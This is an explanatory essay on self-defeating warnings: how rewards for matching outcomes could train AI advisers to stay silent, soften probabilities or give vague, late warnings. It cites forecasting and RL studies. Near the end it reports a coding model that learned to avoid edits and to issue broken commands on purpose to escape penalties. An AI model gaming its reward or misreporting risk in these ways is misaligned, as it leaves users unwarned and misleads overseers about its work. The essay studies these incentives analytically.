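# Self-defeating warnings and rewards for accurate prediction

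## What is a self-defeating warning, and why would a reward punish it?

A self-defeating warning leads people to act in ways that prevent the predicted harm or make it less likely. Many of the most useful warnings work this way. This causes a problem when someone judges the warner by whether the prediction came true.

Suppose an AI assistant with access to a user's bank account warns on Monday that Thursday's rent payment will bounce. The user moves $300 from savings, and the payment clears. Anyone who grades the assistant by comparing its prediction with the outcome will count an error, even though the user got the help the assistant was meant to give.

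There are four possible cases, depending on whether the user acted and whether the harm would have happened if nobody had acted.

| | The user acts | The user does not act |
|---|---|---|
| **The harm was coming** | Averted harm. Nothing bad happens; the warning looks wrong. | The harm happens; the warning looks right. |
| **The harm was not coming** | False alarm, acted on. Nothing bad happens; the warning looks wrong. | False alarm, ignored. Nothing bad happens; the warning looks wrong. |

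(The table supposes that precautions always work. In practice some fail, and then harm can follow a heeded warning too.)

An averted harm and a false alarm that the user acted on both leave a record of a warning, a precaution and no harm. The record doesn't show whether moving the money spared the user a penalty fee and an angry landlord or was unnecessary. The only warning in the table that earns full marks is the one the user ignored before the harm happened.

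In the bank example, an engineer could correct for the warning's effect by subtracting the $300 from Thursday's balance and checking whether the rent would still have cleared. Few harms can be checked this way. If an assistant urges someone to see a doctor about chest pain and no heart attack follows, nobody can tell whether one would have happened without the appointment. In *Capital Markets and Oracles*, the legal scholar Levmore (2026) describes a teacher who warns a student that they will probably fail. The student studies and passes, so the teacher looks mistaken and the next warning carries less weight. Levmore concludes that a prediction is truly tested only if people ignore it or never hear of it, or if the event would have happened regardless. Levmore also points out that people sometimes thank the teacher anyway, but a formula that compares forecasts with outcomes doesn't count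 their thanks.

### How a reward changes a model

An unfair scorecard annoys a human forecaster, who can argue with it, but training may use such a scorecard to change a machine-learning model.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a rule gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, used this method to train a language model on questions about news events, such as whether André Ventura would win the Portuguese presidential runoff. The model reasoned through each question eight separate times, ending each time with a probability. The researchers scored each probability against the outcome and subtracted the average of the eight scores. Training then made the above-average attempts more likely and the below-average ones less likely.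 The reward depended only on the final probability and the outcome, so the quality of the reasoning mattered only through its effect on the forecast.

An outcome-matching reward is high when the outcome matches the adviser's forecast. Nothing in the training procedure checks why a forecast missed. Training strengthens any habit that tends to raise the score, whether or not anybody wanted it.

Developers have decent reasons to want such a reward. The obvious alternative is to ask people to rate advice when they receive it, but they often cannot yet tell whether it is good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses, with another language model playing the customer. When the reward came from the customer's immediate rating, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the customers' choices fell. One shopping chatbot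 told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the sets on offer had 8K resolution, when neither did. Liang and colleagues attribute the problem to raters having to guess how the advice will turn out, because the adviser's own words influence that guess. Their remedy was to show raters a simulated outcome before asking for a rating.

That remedy rewards how things went for the customer rather than whether a prediction was correct. Both kinds of reward are attractive because the grading waits until the facts are in. Outcomes also look objective and cost little. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) describe the passage of time as a source of free labels that need no human annotators. They trained a model on 5,120 resolved questions, and it then forecast better than a model from the same family seven times its size. *FutureWorld* (2026) applies the idea in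 live use, with a training system that stores a model's predictions, waits for the events, fills in the rewards and then updates the model.

The argument that outcomes are a neutral test of predictions depends on the outcomes being "independent of the model", an assumption *Future-as-Label* states explicitly. This holds for a court ruling issued before training began, but not for the rent payment, because the user read the warning and could act on it.

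### Putting numbers on it

The risk if nobody acts, p, is the probability of the harm when no one takes a precaution in response to a warning. The user heeds the warning with probability c, and the precaution then removes a share e of the risk. The effect of the warning, h = c × e, is the share of the risk that the warning removes on average. The risk that remains after a warning is p × (1 − h).

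For the rent payment, suppose p is 0.8. If three in four users respond to such a warning, c is 0.75. A transfer sometimes arrives late or falls short, so suppose e is 0.8. Then h is 0.6, and the warning cuts the chance of a bounced payment from 80% to 32%.

Forecasters who give probabilities usually want a proper scoring rule, a formula under which honest reporting gives the best expected score, provided the forecast cannot affect the outcome. The most common is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives a benchmark of 0.25, the score of a forecaster with no skill who always says 50%. Where training maximises a reward, as in the news-forecasting experiment, the reward is the negative of the Brier score.

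Suppose first that the assistant says 80% and the user never sees the message. If the payment bounces, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it clears, the score is 0.8² = 0.64. Eight in ten such payments bounce, so the average is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Lowering the forecast to 60% would give an average of 0.20, and raising it to 95% would give about 0.18. The honest forecast has the lowest, and therefore best, average score, as it should under a proper scoring rule.

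If the user sees the message, only 32% of the payments bounce, and the same honest 80% forecast has an average squared error of 0.32 × 0.04 + 0.68 × 0.64 = 0.448. That is nearly three times the earlier error, and much worse than the 0.25 the assistant would get by saying 50% every time. The assistant knows just as much about the account in both cases, and the error rises only because the user heeded the warning. For some values of p and h, an adviser scored this way does better to say nothing.

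The version of the model that Turtel and colleagues trained on the Brier score improved its score from 0.186 to 0.165 on questions it had not seen before. In the rent example, the penalty for being heeded is 0.288, more than ten times that improvement. The ratio is weak evidence because the settings are very different and the rent figures are invented, but it suggests that the effect may not be negligible compared with the improvements developers are looking for.

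The problem is partly that the assistant's 80% is a forecast of what will happen if the user does nothing, but the score compares it with what happened after the user acted. A conditional forecast, which gives a separate probability for each action the user might take, would at least state the claim correctly. Levmore's clever teacher does roughly this by telling the student that failure is likely without more study and much less likely with fifty hours of it. Someone would still have to score the probabilities for the actions the user didn't take.

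### From Jonah to fixed points

The complaint is at least as old as the Book of Jonah. In *Jonah 3–4* (English Standard Version), the prophet Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days. The people believe him, fast and put on sackcloth, and God spares them. Jonah is furious, and tells God that he had fled to Tarshish because he expected this to happen. *The Midrash on Jonah*, a rabbinic retelling in the Posen Library, explains why he wanted to avoid it. He had earlier been sent to warn Jerusalem, and when the city repented and survived, the Israelites called him a false prophet. He did not want the same name among the other nations. Levmore writes that the rescue of Nineveh surprised Jonah, but in the biblical text Jonah says he expected it. This difference matters because a warner who foresees the penalty has a reason to keep quiet.

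In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern used this problem to argue against economic forecasting. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his claim that any forecast published with authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome, and so would invalidate itself. In *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, the philosopher Harel (2026) repeats a standard illustration from the 1960s, in which an economist predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price, the growers believe the prediction and use their land for other things, and the glut never happens.

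The sociologist Robert K. Merton wrote in 1936 about "self-defeating prediction", in which a prediction changes behaviour so that it fails. Econlib's *Unintended Consequences* illustrates his idea with the warnings of mass starvation that helped to spur advances in farm productivity. Merton is better known for the opposite case, the self-fulfilling prediction, which changes behaviour so that it comes true. In Merton (1948), *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, depositors hear a false rumour that a sound bank is insolvent, rush to withdraw their money, and thereby ruin the bank. A footnote there calls the self-defeating kind a "suicidal prophecy". Merton also remarks that the prophet of a self-fulfilling prophecy will point to events as proof of having been right all along. A reward for matching the outcome would count the rumour as correct, so it can reward the rumour too much as well as the useful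 warning too little.

Machine-learning researchers now call both kinds performative prediction, meaning a prediction that changes the probability of what it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give an everyday example of each. A video site that expects a visitor to like a clip displays it prominently, and so the visitor clicks on it. A traffic service forecasts that a road will be empty, and drivers who see the forecast fill it.

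In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, gave a formal reply to Morgenstern's pessimism. They argued that a forecaster can allow for the forecast's own effect by finding a fixed point, a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it. Simon's argument can be pictured as a square with the published forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 1. The diagonal marks every forecast that comes true. If the line showing the outcome for each forecast runs unbroken from the left edge to the right edge and stays inside the square, it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

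The rent payment has such a point if users respond more readily to more alarming numbers. Suppose that stating a probability q removes a fraction 0.75 × q of the risk. A forecast of 80% then lowers the risk to 32%, as before. A forecast of 50% lowers it to 0.8 × (1 − 0.375) = 50%, so that forecast is still accurate after users respond to it.

Critics accept the mathematics but dispute the premises. Harel collects several cases in which the line relating forecasts to outcomes has a break. Shoppers, for instance, may respond very differently to $40 than to $39.99. Warnings seem especially prone to such breaks because people and software often act on a threshold. If every user ignores a stated risk of 60% or less and acts on anything higher, and the true risk is 80% when they do nothing and 16% when they act, then no forecast can match the true risk. Harel adds that people sometimes invent new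 responses to a forecast, which nobody can specify in advance.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that outcomes need not respond continuously to forecasts if the forecaster can randomise. With the threshold at 60%, a forecaster can make the average forecast equal the average outcome by forecasting just under 60% about two times in three and just over 60% otherwise. The result is quite general, and Perdomo shows that learning algorithms can find such forecasts efficiently. But he also proves that forecasts can pass demanding tests of agreement with outcomes while explaining none of the variation in those outcomes, and he warns that accurate predictions of this sort are often undesirable.

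The rent payment shows one way that can happen. Half the users who hear the accurate forecast of 50% have their payment bounce, compared with fewer than a third of those who hear the inaccurate forecast of 80%.

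## When does a reward for accuracy make an adviser withhold or soften a warning?

In the rent example, the user lowered the assistant's score by acting on its warning. Whether that changes what an adviser tells people depends on whether another option would score better than the warning. In the simplest case, the only other option is to say nothing.

### Warning or silence

Suppose an assistant knows that its user has parked on a street where wardens hand out $100 fines on Tuesday mornings. It can warn the user to expect a fine or stay silent, which the grader counts as a prediction that nothing will happen. A correct prediction earns one point and a wrong one earns none.

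Researchers who test AI forecasters commonly report a version of this score. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), they count any probability of 50% or more as a "yes" and report the share of questions the model got right. The paper recommends against using this score as a main measure because it gives a forecaster no reason to state honest probabilities. The score is still the obvious way to grade an adviser that gives warnings without probabilities.

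A warning proves right if the harm happens anyway, which has probability p × (1 − h). Silence proves right if the harm doesn't happen, which has probability 1 − p. The warning therefore earns more on average only if p(1 − h) is greater than 1 − p. Moving the terms in p to one side gives p(2 − h) > 1, so warning pays only if

p > 1/(2 − h).

| Effect of the warning (h) | Warning pays only if p exceeds | Warning right when p = 0.8 | Silence right when p = 0.8 |
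|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 8% | 20% |
| 1 | never | 0% | 20% |

In the rent payment example, where p is 0.8 and h is 0.6, a reward for accuracy still favors warning. A warning is right only 32% of the time, but that is better than the 20% for silence.

In the parked-car example, by contrast, a reward for accuracy favors silence. Suppose wardens would fine 80 of 100 drivers if nobody moved (p = 0.8 again). Nine in ten drivers heed a warning (c = 0.9), and moving the car to a $5 garage always prevents the fine (e = 1), so h is 0.9. If the assistant warns everyone, 90 drivers pay for the garage and 8 of the other 10 get a fine, so the assistant is right 8 times. If it stays silent, 80 drivers get a fine and it is right about the other 20.

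The average driver loses $12.50 with the warning ($8.00 in fines and $4.50 in garage fees) and $80 without it. The silent assistant costs its users more than six times as much, but it gets two and a half times the score, so training that tries both messages often enough will make silence more likely.

Moving the car is worth paying $5 for whenever the risk of a $100 fine is above 5%, but warning the drivers is worthwhile for the assistant only when the risk is above 91%. Part of this gap would exist even if nobody read the message, because a yes-or-no score rewards silence when the harm is less than 50% likely. The rest, from 50% to 91%, exists because drivers act on warnings, and it includes the warnings most people would most want.

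By the same formula, when the risk is p, warning a driver improves the assistant's score only if h is below 2 − 1/p, which is 0.75 for a risk of 80%. At that risk, the assistant scores better by warning a driver who ignores half its messages, and by saying nothing to one who acts on nine in ten. If users gradually came to trust an adviser, it could eventually score best by no longer warning them.

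The incentive to warn also depends heavily on how the grader scores silence. If silence scores zero, a correct warning gets one point and a wrong warning loses one, then warning raises the expected score only when p(1 − h) is above one half. A warning that removes half the risk or more can never meet that condition, however certain the harm was, so the assistant would stop warning about the rent as well.

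### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Weather services can penalise misses and false alarms differently, which makes more sense than treating them alike. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) describes a scoring method developed at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology and illustrates it with a fictitious town on a river. The townspeople judge that failing to warn of a flood above six metres is about four times as bad as a false alarm. The service should then warn whenever the probability of such a flood is at least 20%, and the penalty is 0.8 for a miss and 0.2 for a false alarm. In general, the threshold is the penalty for a false alarm divided by the sum of the two penalties.

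That rule assumes that the warning doesn't change the outcome. If it can, and the penalty for a miss is m times the penalty for a false alarm, the same steps as before give a threshold of 1/(m + 1 − h). When m is 4, the threshold is 20% for a warning that nobody heeds, about 24% when h is 0.9, and 25% for a warning that always works. The assistant would warn all the drivers on the street. So a grader who penalises misses properly removes most of the incentive to stay silent, although the next comparison shows that this doesn't determine which warning the user gets.

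The Bureau's own examples avoid the problem more thoroughly because they score forecasts of the hazard, not the damage. A flood warning may lead a school to evacuate, but it can't lower the river. Similarly, withholding a heat warning doesn't improve a forecaster's score when the temperature is what's being scored. In a simulation of a million days, Taggart and Wilke compared two forecasters with identical information about dangerous heat. The one who warned when the rules said to had an average error of 0.0333, while the one who held back until she was more certain had a worse error, 0.0352.

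Taggart and Wilke add that an agency could apply the method to impacts if it had suitable data, and the UK's Met Office already bases its warning levels on likely impact. If an agency graded its flood warnings by how many people were stranded, a warning that led to a successful evacuation would count as an error.

### Choosing the words

So far the assistant has had one warning to give, but in practice it can phrase a warning in many ways, some of which prompt more people to act. Suppose the risk of a fine is 95%. A vague warning that parking in this neighbourhood can be expensive removes only 10% of that risk. A specific warning with the street, the time and the nearest garage removes 80% of it.

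| Message | Effect (h) | Right | Drivers who get a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague warning | 0.1 | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Specific warning | 0.8 | 19% | 19% |
| Silence | none | 5% | 95% |

Once the assistant has warned, its chance of being right equals the driver's chance of being fined, so any change to the message that makes a fine less likely lowers the assistant's accuracy by the same amount. Penalizing misses more heavily doesn't make the specific warning score better than the vague one. When a miss is penalized four times as heavily as a false alarm, silence becomes by far the worst option, but the specific warning still has an average penalty of 0.81, compared with 0.145 for the vague one.

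Because of this, silence is rarely an adviser's highest-scoring option. When the risk of harm is above 50%, a warning that nobody acts on scores highest. The table understates the advantage of vagueness because both messages in it are checked against the same fine. If the grader counted any parking expense as a hit, the vague message would be right even more often.

We can use the formula to predict how warnings would change under such a reward, but nobody has yet observed one causing these changes.

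The first is vagueness, as in the table. The second is advice that is hard to act on. The assistant might describe the danger accurately but leave out the garage. Third, warnings might come late. Early on Tuesday, with the warden already in the street, the risk might be 98% and a warning might reduce it by only 5%, so a warning would be right 93% of the time. Delay helps the score because the harm is more certain and less can be done about it. Finally, an adviser with room for only one message would score better by choosing a harm that its user can't prevent. Suppose a storm has a 90% chance of delaying a traveller's flight, and the traveller's passport has expired, with a 95% chance that the airline will refuse it. The traveller needs to hear about the passport, but a warning that removes nine tenths of that risk is right less than 10% of the time, while a warning about the storm is right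 90% of the time.

Each of these predictions depends on how people respond to warnings, and the evidence on that is less clear-cut than the argument. In *The Complete Message is the Best Message*, Sutton, Olson and colleagues (2025) tested emergency alerts for five hazards, including blackouts, heavy snow and chemical releases. When alerts followed a complete, standard format, people understood them better, believed them more and were more confident that they could do what the alerts asked. This supports the idea that a fuller message has a larger effect, but the experiment measured what people thought of the alerts, not how they acted.

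Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues (2020), in *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making*, tested warnings during real storms. They randomly gave users of a Swiss weather app either a standard wind warning or one that also described likely impacts, such as falling branches or damaged roofs. Among the roughly 1,400 people who found the warning relevant to them, the extra detail made no difference to their reported response. The standard warnings already stated the place and time and gave advice such as securing loose objects, so the trial compared two fairly specific messages. The result is a reason to doubt that every added detail raises h, but it doesn't tell us much about a warning without a place, time or advice.

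The same trial complicates the prediction about lateness. People who read the warning during the wind, or shortly before it, reported a stronger response than those who read it more than six hours ahead. Part of this may come from the scale, which gave four or five points for action already taken and at most three for action planned. Someone who read the warning the evening before and intended to stay at home would score lower than someone who had just brought in the garden chairs. But Weyrich and colleagues favour another explanation, fear of an imminent threat, and that effect could well be real too. A last-minute warning may raise c, the chance that someone heeds it, while lowering e, the share of the risk that the precaution can still remove. A reward for accuracy favours delay only if e falls by more than c rises. That seems safe to assume for a parked car or an evacuation, but less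 safe for a tornado, where people need only reach the basement. Weyrich and colleagues cite earlier work on tornadoes in which warnings up to about 15 minutes ahead reduced deaths, while longer ones were associated with more deaths than no warning at all.

The nearest evidence from AI training concerns facts, not warnings. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes training a small language model to write long answers and rewarding it for the share of its claims that a checking program could confirm. That share rose from 45% to about 70%, but when another model compared the new answers with the original model's, it preferred the new ones only 43.5% of the time. In an early experiment, when a model was asked who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

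Chen and colleagues also write that a reward for factuality alone produced much shorter and less detailed answers, but their published comparison doesn't support this. The average number of confirmed facts per answer rose from 23.5 to 30, though the answers became less relevant. No answer could change the facts about Leon Wildes, so the experiment doesn't cover cases where a user acts on an answer and changes the outcome. It does show that a model rewarded for being right can learn to shift towards things that are easy to get right, and the predictions about wording rely on this.

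### When the warning is a probability

A developer might hope to fix this problem by having the adviser report probabilities. The adviser then wouldn't have to choose between warning and staying silent, and the Brier score gives partial credit for a probability close to the outcome.

Suppose the assistant reports a probability r. Nine in ten drivers read the message, and some are more cautious than others, so a report of 80% prompts 80% of readers to act and a report of 40% prompts 40%. The remaining risk, q, is p(1 − kr), where p is the risk if no driver acts and k is the share of that risk that a report of 100% would remove. Here p is 0.8 and k is 0.9, so q = 0.8 − 0.72r.

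The expected Brier score is q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r², which simplifies to r² + q(1 − 2r). Putting in the value of q gives

2.44r² − 2.32r + 0.8.

This is a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at r = 2.32/4.88, or about 0.475, so the assistant gets its best score by telling drivers that the risk is a little under one half.

| Report | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Drivers who get a fine | Average cost to a driver |
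|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.506 | 22% | $26 |
| 47.5% | 0.249 | 46% | $48 |
| 0% (silence) | 0.800 | 80% | $80 |

The hope was partly justified, because silence now scores badly. But softening the report halves the assistant's error and doubles the number of fines. The best report is almost exactly the same under the logarithmic score, the other common proper scoring rule. How far the reported number drops depends on how strongly people respond. If k were 0.3, the best report would be about 62%.

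In this simple model of how people respond, the Brier score can also reward an adviser for exaggerating a warning. For any p and k, the same algebra gives a best report of p(2 + k)/(2 + 4pk), which is lower than p when p is above 25% and higher when p is below it. For a risk of 10% with k at 0.9, the best report is about 12%. The slight overstatement makes an unlikely harm even less likely, so the outcome is easier to predict, and this improves the expected score by more than the overstatement reduces it. If a medical assistant played down a 5% risk of something terrible, this effect would not explain it.

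The theorems about proper scoring rules assume that the forecast can't affect the outcome, so none of this contradicts them. McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, worked out what happens without that assumption. They had in mind an "oracle" AI, which only answers questions and takes no actions of its own. They show that the best-scoring report generally differs from what the forecaster believes will happen once the report is out. For the Brier score with two outcomes, their condition for the best report comes down to

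r − q = s × (r − 0.5),

where s is the slope of the response, meaning how much the risk changes for each unit of change in the report. The left side is the forecaster's error. The right side is the forecaster's gain from steering the outcome towards something more predictable, and it disappears if the report has no influence or sits at exactly 50%. In the parking example s is −0.72, the best report is 0.475 and the risk that follows is 0.458. Both sides come to about 0.018.

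By this measure the softened report is nearly honest, since 46% of drivers are fined after hearing a forecast of 47.5%. Oesterheld and colleagues defend the standard by arguing that people can rely on a forecast that matches what happens after they hear it. So one could reasonably argue that the assistant has only learned to account for how its audience reacts, and that 80% was the misleading number.

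Which number is better depends on what it will be used for. A city budgeting for revenue from fines wants to know what share of drivers will be fined, and 47.5% is a good answer. A driver deciding whether to move the car needs to know the chance of a fine if it stays put, which is 80%. If the only garage nearby charged $60, a driver who heard 80% would sensibly pay to avoid a $100 fine, while one who heard 47.5% would sensibly leave the car where it was. Most warnings are for people in the driver's position. A fixed point wouldn't help them either, since in this example it is 46.5%.

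Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated the Brier score and found that errors above 5 to 10 percentage points were common. But their simulations with two outcomes cover only slopes from 0 to 1, where a higher forecast makes the event more likely, as in a bank run. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) contains the closest published match to a softened warning. In one of its two models, extreme forecasts make the event less predictable. For example, if an election forecast calls one candidate a near-certain winner, that candidate's supporters may stay at home. Forecasters in this model score best by understating probabilities above 50% and overstating those below. If the true probability is 80% and there is no penalty for misreporting, Chan's formulas imply that a forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting about 68%. In the other model, the event's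 probability moves towards the forecast, and the incentives reverse.

Chan's first model fits warnings only loosely, because a forecast in that model can only pull the probability towards 50%, whereas a good warning can push it close to zero. In both cases, though, the direction of the distortion depends on how people respond, so a developer who doesn't know how they respond can't correct the distortion by adding a fixed amount to every forecast probability.

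These results all show which report scores best, but not whether a forecaster will find it. Human forecasters do seem to notice how they are scored. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) quotes a user in the top 1% on one platform on whether the US government would bring an antitrust case against Apple, Amazon or Facebook. The user could earn a lot of points from a yes, but a no could come only years later, when the user would probably no longer care. The paper concludes that this forecaster had stopped reporting true probabilities.

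*Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) studies the same temptation formally. A volcanologist who predicts an eruption gets credit soon only if it comes soon, and so has a reason to overstate the chance of an early one. Data from a real forecasting tournament gave strong evidence that people respond to such incentives by misreporting. Both cases concern the timing of the reward, not forecasts that change the event, so they only partly support the argument. But they make it hard to assume that professional pride will stop a forecaster from giving the better rewarded answer. Whether today's AI training offers models the same temptation depends on how developers build the rewards.

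### When people act only above a threshold

In the parking example, the assistant softened its warning because the drivers differed in caution. Each point it took off the forecast led a few more of them to ignore the warning. The assistant has a different incentive when all users act at the same threshold.

Suppose every driver who reads the message moves their car if the reported risk is above a threshold t, and otherwise leaves it. The risk is 0.8 if nobody moves their car, and a warning above the threshold cuts it to 0.08. The assistant's two serious options are to report a number just low enough that nobody moves, or one just high enough that they do.

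| Drivers act above | Report at the threshold | Report just over the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Score 0.170; 80% get a fine | Score 0.458; 8% get a fine |
| 30% | Score 0.410; 80% get a fine | Score 0.122; 8% get a fine |

With the threshold at 70%, the assistant does best by reporting 70%. This understates the risk only slightly, but the effect is very large because nobody moves their car. An auditor who compared the forecasts with the fines would find them reasonably accurate. With the threshold at 30%, the assistant does best by reporting just over 30%. Almost every driver then moves the car, although the reported risk is less than half the true risk of leaving it there.

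The change comes when the threshold t is exactly 50%. The two scores differ by the drop in risk multiplied by (1 − 2t), which is zero when t is one half, for any two risks on either side of the threshold. Boeken and colleagues give an example with this threshold. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half; if they act there are few cases, and if they don't there are many. As with the 60% threshold described earlier, no single forecast can be correct, and a forecaster who wants the best Brier score will say 50% or slightly more. Both forecasts score about 0.25, so the forecaster has almost no stake in whether the epidemic happens.

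People who weigh up costs sensibly probably often have thresholds below 50%. Moving the car is worth $5 at any risk above 5%, and the townspeople on Taggart and Wilke's river wanted warnings at 50%, 25% and 20%, with the lowest figure for the worst flood. When precautions are a small burden compared with the harm, careful users act on small probabilities, and an assistant rewarded by the Brier score still gives them a warning that works. But the number it reports can be far below the risk of ignoring the warning. With drivers who act at 5%, the assistant would get its best score by reporting 8%, which is exactly the share who then get a fine, but only a tenth of the risk they would have run by staying.

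Careful users set thresholds above 50% only when precautions are expensive, and then they lose less by missing the warning. If the garage cost $60, the average driver would lose $62 with the warning and $80 without it. The difference is $18, compared with $67.50 when the garage cost $5. The worst case is a user who needs a lot of convincing to take a cheap precaution. Someone who won't spend $5 until the risk passes 70% gets a forecast of 70%, leaves the car, and is usually fined.

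## Do current ways of training AI systems create this pressure?

Researchers who reward language models for accurate forecasts mostly train them on events that have already happened. The model's warnings can't prevent these events, so softening a warning earns it no extra reward. Some companies train models on the reactions of live users, who can act on what they read, but the rewards these companies have described don't measure accuracy. Records of the past cause a subtler problem, because they include many cases in which other people's warnings prevented harm.

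### Training on events that are already over

For *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues generated yes-or-no questions from news published up to a series of cutoff dates between July 2024 and January 2025. A separate language model with access to later news looked up the answers, and training began only after every question had an answer. The model in training, Qwen3-32B, read news from before each question's cutoff date and made four forecasts per question. The reward for each forecast was the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.

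Suppose the model was asked whether a bank would fail by March, and the bank survived. The model's four attempts put the chance of failure at 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. The 20% attempt scores best, so training favours it. If the model had predicted 99%, its score would have been very poor, but the bank would still have survived. Over many questions, the model can raise its average score only by predicting better.

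Training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions that people wrote for the forecasting site Metaculus. Its calibration error, the average gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 0.22 to 0.10. Turtel and colleagues say they did not evaluate feedback loops after deployment.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a model search the web and read pages to gather evidence for its forecasts. They used 2,113 resolved questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and set a cut-off date 7 to 90 days before each question was resolved. Filters were meant to remove anything published after the cut-off. The model's reward was one minus the Brier score, or 0.55 if it gave no forecast. A forecast of 50% earns 0.75 whatever the outcome, so giving no forecast was never the best choice.

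Training reduced the model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and its searches per question from 3.8 to 2.25. The trained model also gave a forecast almost every time, up from 79% before training. Some of that increase probably comes from learning to finish within the ten turns allowed, but it fits the earlier point that the score for silence affects how often an adviser speaks. On 265 new questions, the trained model's Brier score was 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256 but worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%.

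In both projects the model answers one question at a time. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead tests agents that keep watch for weeks in a replay of real news, market prices and social media posts. In one task, an agent follows eight Polymarket questions for four weeks and tries to alert its user up to 24 hours before a sudden price move. The score combines the share of alerts that were right with the share of price moves the agent caught, so false alarms lower it. No combination of model and set-up averaged above 17 out of 100 on this task.

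In the replay, nobody receives the alerts and prices move exactly as they did in 2026, so if an agent predicts a rise and none comes, it has raised a genuine false alarm. With live traders, the alerts would probably be self-fulfilling rather than self-defeating, because traders who buy after an alert help to cause the rise.

Jin and colleagues also added a daily note to the text some agents read, leaving the model itself unchanged. The note listed the agent's past alerts, what had happened since, and statistics such as the number of false positives. It improved the average alert score in three of six comparisons, made no difference in one and lowered it in two. If an assistant's users heed its warnings, the same kind of note would list averted harms as false alarms. Reading it could make the assistant more reluctant to warn, even without retraining.

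A forecaster can be safe from this pressure even when predicting future events. The forecasts that *FutureWorld* stores can't change the answers as long as nobody acts on them.

### Learning from other people's successful warnings

Even when a model can't affect the outcomes it trains on, earlier warnings may have affected them. Suppose an archive describes 100 dams with the same kind of crack. If nobody did anything, 80% of them would fail. Engineers publicly warned about 90 of them, and the owners lowered the water, which cut the risk of failure at those dams from 80% to 8%. Nobody noticed the cracks in the other 10.

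| | Dams | Failures | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers raised the alarm | 90 | 7 | 8% |
| Nobody noticed | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| All dams | 100 | 15 | 15% |

A model trained on this archive can correctly learn that dams rarely fail after a loud alarm. Given only the crack, it will learn that such cracks lead to failure 15% of the time. Both forecasts are accurate as long as engineers keep raising alarms and owners keep responding. But an owner who has just found a crack and asks whether to lower the water needs to know the chance of failure if the water stays high, which is 80%.

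Unlike in the parking example, the model isn't steering anyone. A proper scoring rule correctly rewards it for predicting 15%, which is the best forecast for a dam drawn from the archive. The error comes from treating that number as the risk of doing nothing. A model that also had data on what the owners did could separate the two groups, but it would have only ten dams from which to learn that risk. Those ten might also be unusual, for instance because engineers rarely visit small dams. If the engineers had caught every crack, the archive would contain no direct evidence of the risk of doing nothing.

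Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, cite a real medical case in which a model rated patients with asthma as having a lower risk from pneumonia, because doctors had been treating them more aggressively. A hospital that used the prediction to give those patients less care would have removed the reason for their low risk. Hospitals can add to this problem by retraining a model on patients whose doctors heeded its earlier alerts.

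It is unclear how much this pressure affects models trained on news questions. Many of these questions concern elections or company results, where warnings probably have little effect on the outcome. Questions about bank failures, epidemics or government shutdowns seem more susceptible, because a prominent warning often prompts someone to step in.

### Training on users who can act

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains models on what its users do. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, an undated post by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. In their simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.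 Cursor collected users' reactions and released an updated model every couple of hours. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

So live feedback can teach a model when to withhold a suggestion. That was the aim here, and a programmer loses little by not seeing a doubtful one. But this case is the reverse of a self-defeating warning, because the prediction comes true when the user follows it.

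A second Cursor model came closer to withholding something useful. Composer writes and edits code on request, and part of its reward depended on the edits it made. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. When this was left unchecked, the rate of editing fell steeply. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. Composer had also learned to issue broken commands deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score because Cursor was discarding examples with broken commands.

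Both habits avoid a penalty by doing less, though neither involves a forecast. Cursor could see the editing rate fall because it counted edits, and a company could count warnings just as easily. But it would be harder to spot warnings becoming less specific, and a company might mistake fewer warnings for fewer false alarms.

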